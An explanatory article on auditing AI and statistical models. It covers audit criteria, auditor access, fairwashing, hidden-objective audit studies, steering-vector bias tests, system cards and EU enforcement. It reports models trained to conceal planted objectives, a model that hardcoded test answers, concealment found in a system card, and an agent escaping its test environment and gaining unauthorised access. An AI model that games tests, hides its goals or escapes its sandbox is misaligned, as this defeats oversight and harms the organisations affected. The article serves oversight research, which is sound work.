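- Limits: the dataset has no children and few people over 95, and treatment has changed since the 1990s. The graphs do not show what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's treatment.
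- Monitoring: who checks the results, how often, and what would make the hospital stop using the model. Suppose it sends 2,000 patients home with an average predicted risk of 1%. About 20 should die, and 29 or more would die by chance only about 3% of the time, so 29 deaths could trigger a review. The hospital should also watch for changes in its records. If staff began to enter normal heart rates instead of zero, the model would receive values between 40 and 120, for which it had no training data at all.

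## What does an audit of a model require?

An audit gives outsiders an independent check on a model. Without one, even if a hospital has validated its model carefully, they must trust the hospital's own account of that validation. An audit requires criteria that the model could fail, an auditor with no stake in the result, enough access to do the work, and methods that could expose a false claim. The auditor must also keep a record of the work, and somebody must have the power to act on the findings.

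### Criteria, independence and records

An auditor cannot check a claim that a lending model is "fair" until somebody defines the word. A usable criterion might be that changing an applicant's gender never changes the probability of approval by more than one percentage point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for auditing companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its published policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures, because a company that chose the test could choose one it would pass.

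The company under audit often pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard to warn of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

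An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company. The best-known product may be well protected while a version built for one customer has weaker safeguards. A model can also become riskier without any change to its weights when the developer adds a new tool or relaxes a filter. The auditor's report therefore needs to record the model's version and settings, the auditor's access and methods, and the assumptions behind each conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. In the lending case, a finding about one version would expire when the lender retrained the model.

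A private auditor can report a failure but usually cannot make the company fix it. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the auditing while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and penalise negligent audits.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out what auditors can do with different kinds of access. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model. An auditor can have either outside-the-box or white-box access without the other.

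| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Running test sets; searching for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | More efficient searches |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients | Stronger attacks; interpretability; further training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tracing faults to their source; choosing tests that the developer skipped |

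An auditor only needs to query a model to compare its decisions on two applications that differ in one detail. But queries cannot rule out failures on untested inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault.

White-box access makes the search for failures much faster. An auditor looking for a small change to an image that makes a classifier fail can use the gradient, which shows how each number in the image affects the output. With the weights, the auditor can calculate the gradient in about one forward and one backward pass through the network. An auditor who can only query the model can estimate it by changing one number at a time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so each estimate takes about 150,000 queries. For language models, white-box searches also find failures caused by strings of apparent nonsense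 that a person would be very unlikely to try.

Further training can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a language model's safety training.

Interpretability could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries can show only that it did not do so in the conversations the auditor tried. If no classifier could detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers. Detecting the user's politics there would be weaker evidence that it does, because a model can register someone's politics without using the information.

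Training data can explain a fault that is only partly visible in the model's outputs. In the pneumonia case, someone needed the hospital records to learn that a heart rate of zero meant normal or unmeasured. Researchers have also found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used training datasets by examining the data directly.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system actually behaves, and the same test works on both a scorecard and a neural network. The paper leaves open when stronger access is necessary, so it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest. Queries are the most direct way to show that a harm occurs, and the other kinds of access help an auditor find and explain it.

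### Why developers refuse

Developers worry that auditors could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers also resist deeper access because it could expose poor performance, security weaknesses or careless risk management, damaging their reputation and possibly making them legally liable. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

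Auditors and developers can reduce the risk of leaks in several ways. An auditor can run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop the tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. The interfaces still need work, because someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from certain internal results.

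None of this helps if the developer's real concern is embarrassment. Casper and colleagues think developers will keep restricting access unless the law requires more. In December 2025, nearly two years after the Casper paper, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user.

### How an explanation can make a biased model look fair

Suppose a lender's model approves 700 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The lender gives the auditor a short rule list that imitates the model but approves 600 men and 600 women. The list can disagree with the model on as few as 200 of the 2,000 applicants, which is a fidelity of 90%. An auditor who sees only the list would not learn that the model refuses more women than men.

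If two groups are the same size and their approval rates differ by $g$, an imitation of the model can hide the gap by changing a share $g/2$ of all decisions. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this practice fairwashing in 2019 and built a program that searches for rule lists that look fair but closely imitate an unfair model. Many rule lists may imitate a model about equally well, so a lender can choose one that makes its model look fair.

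Reporting fidelity separately for men and women would not expose this list, because fidelity could be 90% for both. The auditor would have to notice that whenever the list and the model disagree about a woman, the model refuses her and the list approves her, while the reverse holds for men. Ignoring the list and counting the model's own decisions is simpler.

Explanations that the auditor computes can also mislead. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detect the artificial applications that LIME and SHAP generate as queries. The models discriminate against real applicants but not in their responses to these queries, so the explanations can hide the discrimination.

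### The search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault that a developer had planted and concealed. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would earn a high score from the program that rates answers in training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then examined the model, and three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

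The three successful teams had access to the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This supports giving auditors wider access, but only one team worked without it. The successful teams could also search the training data for clues, so their success cannot be attributed to interpretability alone.

To compare tools more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess by giving them discreet answers to imitate and, in some cases, also penalising confessions.

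The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, it could chat with a model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Generated prompts: the model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Generated prompts: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
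| Generated prompts: the model completes a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only needed to query the model. A second AI model generated varied prompts for each tool, and without those prompts the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In one example, the model that favoured Anthropic had to write the user's side of a conversation, and it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. However, a normal chat window does not allow these techniques, so an auditor would need a more flexible interface than most users have.

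White-box tools helped with some models, depending on how they were trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and discretion from examples, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best query tool reached 86.6% on the same models. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34% with white-box tools. When training had also penalised confessions, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

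One reason was that the agent followed false leads. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent also sometimes failed to understand correct clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sparse autoencoders helped it discover one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them, though two of the query tools led to 15 successes. A more capable agent might make better use of all these tools.

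### When a model explains itself falsely

If a model can describe its own rule truthfully, an auditor may learn as much by asking it as by looking inside. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions with hidden decision trees. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each tree used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some learned no explanation.

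An AI auditor saw 10 decisions by each model and had to predict 90 others. The table gives its accuracy with different kinds of extra help.

| Extra help | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model replies when asked to explain | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
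| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when the model was truthful. When it was not, the auditor did slightly worse than with no explanation. The difference was within the margin of error, but the auditor named the misleading fields more often than expected by chance.

Gradients and a related method, relevance patching, were the only white-box tools that reliably helped. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, a common tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field it was applied to, whether or not the model used that field.

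Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. If $A$ is the best accuracy an auditor could reach without the tool and $A'$ the best with it, then

$$0 \le A' - A \le \sqrt{I/2}.$$

Here $I$ is the information about the model's decision that the tool adds to what the auditor already has. If the auditor can already work out the decision from a truthful explanation, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If $I$ is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most 5 percentage points.

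### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied faults that arise naturally. They ran language models on many real user requests, had an AI model pick out unexpected answers, and edited the requests to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code that called a function with inputs named "max" and "min", giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30.

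The researchers then gave another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, the predictor could also use one of three tools that read internal activity: a sparse autoencoder, a model that answers questions about the activity, or one that describes it in words. None of the tools improved the predictions, whether the predictor was Claude or a model from OpenAI or Google. The tools often picked up the relevant part of the request and the resulting behaviour but almost never connected the two. The verbal descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

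This is a serious result for tools that read activity, but it does not rule out other methods. The study did not test gradients, which had helped in Pando. It also excluded tools that alter the model's activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast. And it covered only faults whose causes an auditor could find by simply changing the wording. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but think failure here is a bad sign for harder cases that nobody can check.

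When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know the right answer and can compare tools fairly. But the narrow training they use tends to leave unusual traces. Researchers have trained models to keep a word secret, for example, and an auditor can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. A natural fault is usually caused by something in the request itself, so nothing looks out of place. Success on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well a tool would do in a real audit. Failure is more informative, though a tool can also fail because of how the researchers trained the model, as the large differences within AuditBench suggest. Tests on planted behaviours also don't show how common natural faults are.

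### A bias that queries missed

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for white-box audits. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as race or gender. Moving the activity in that direction strengthens the concept without changing the input text.

In one test, language models had to decide whether to convict a defendant. The only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream white English. The table shows the results for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text. The figures are in percentage points, and positive ones mean more convictions for black defendants.

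| Test | Effect on convictions |
|---|---|
| Changing the dialect | +2.9 |
| Stating the speaker's race | −14.7 |
| Steering, with a vector from dialect samples | +19.7 |
| Steering, with a vector from texts about racial identity | +4.6 |

The two query tests disagreed about which group the model treated worse. The two steering tests agreed about the group, but one estimated a bias four times as large as the other. Cyberey and colleagues consider steering the more robust method. Its consistency is encouraging, but steering can produce internal activity that no real defendant's words would cause, and neither query test confirmed a bias of nearly 20 points against black defendants. An auditor should treat the result as a strong reason to investigate further.

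### What developers and regulators do now

Developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes interpretability findings. According to *Section 4a* of an outside summary of the card, interpretability tools regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed none. The same section says that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals. Interpretability tools could be valuable if written reasoning becomes less reliable, as it did in the Gemini training run where Google's penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's reasoning.

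It is hard to know how far to trust these findings. Karvonen and colleagues point out that system cards apply interpretability to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, and usually hedge the results. They also examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone.

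A system card is also the developer's own account, though some cards include outside work. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to support its assessment of automated AI research. Outsiders also review the cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable that card is but does not test the models.

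Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit that would go further:

| Level | Duration | Typical access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information |
| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Grey-box access; safety documents, training logs and staff interviews |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any concern |
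| 4. Very high | Continuous | Enough to detect deliberate deception by the company |

Levels 1 and 2 can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and say the leading ones should soon reach level 2. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

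The European Commission now has some power to act on such findings. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

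Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first use of these rules. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews's report that the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office sent them questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

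*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A credit-scoring audit from scope to finding

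Cyberey and colleagues also carried out a simulated audit of credit decisions, which shows how the steps fit together.

1. Scope: a bank asks a language model to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks.
2. Criterion: the rating must not depend on gender. The framework requires a limit on the effect but leaves its size to the auditor. Suppose the bank allows a change of one percentage point in the probability of a "bad" rating.
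3. Test cases: the researchers turned 1,000 applicant profiles from a German credit dataset into plain sentences. Each profile covers 20 items, including savings, employment and credit history.
4. Gender vector: they ran the model on sentences containing gender stereotypes. They found the direction by giving more weight to sentences that the model itself associated strongly with one gender.
5. Intervention: they removed any existing gender signal from the activity and added a controlled amount.
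6. Measurement: they fitted a straight line to the ratings to see how much they changed with the gender signal.

The fifth step uses the formula

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat v) + \lambda v,$$

where $h$ is the internal activity for one applicant, $v$ is the gender vector and $\hat v$ is the same vector with length 1. The number $\rho$ measures how much gender signal is already present. The researchers varied $\lambda$ from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end.

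They compared the results with two query tests, one that stated the applicant's gender and another that added a first name, using only names that appear in American records for just one sex. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative figure means that women received fewer "bad" ratings than men.

| Model | Stated gender | First names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
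| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Llama 3.1 would pass an audit that only stated the applicant's gender, but it fails the other two tests. A second steering vector, built from different texts, gave a similar figure of −4.82. The researchers also checked whether steering had disturbed anything else, and found that credit history alone accounted for 33% of the variation in Llama's ratings before steering and 34% afterwards.

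The auditor should report the finding's weaknesses. The steering figure is the slope of the line, so it is not directly comparable with a difference between two groups. Since $\lambda$ covers a range of two units, the change from one end to the other would be about 10 points. The result for names also depends heavily on which names are included. When the researchers included every name that belongs to one sex at least 90% of the time, the difference fell to 1.26 points. With a threshold of 80% it was 0.88, which would pass. Names that belong to only one sex may differ from the others in more than gender, for example in ethnic origin.

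The auditor could reasonably conclude that Llama 3.1 does not meet the bank's criterion, because strong signals of gender affect its ratings and put men at a disadvantage. The size of the effect is uncertain. The bank could then reject the model or ask for a correction and a new audit. Before using any version, it would need to repeat the tests with its own instructions and applicants.
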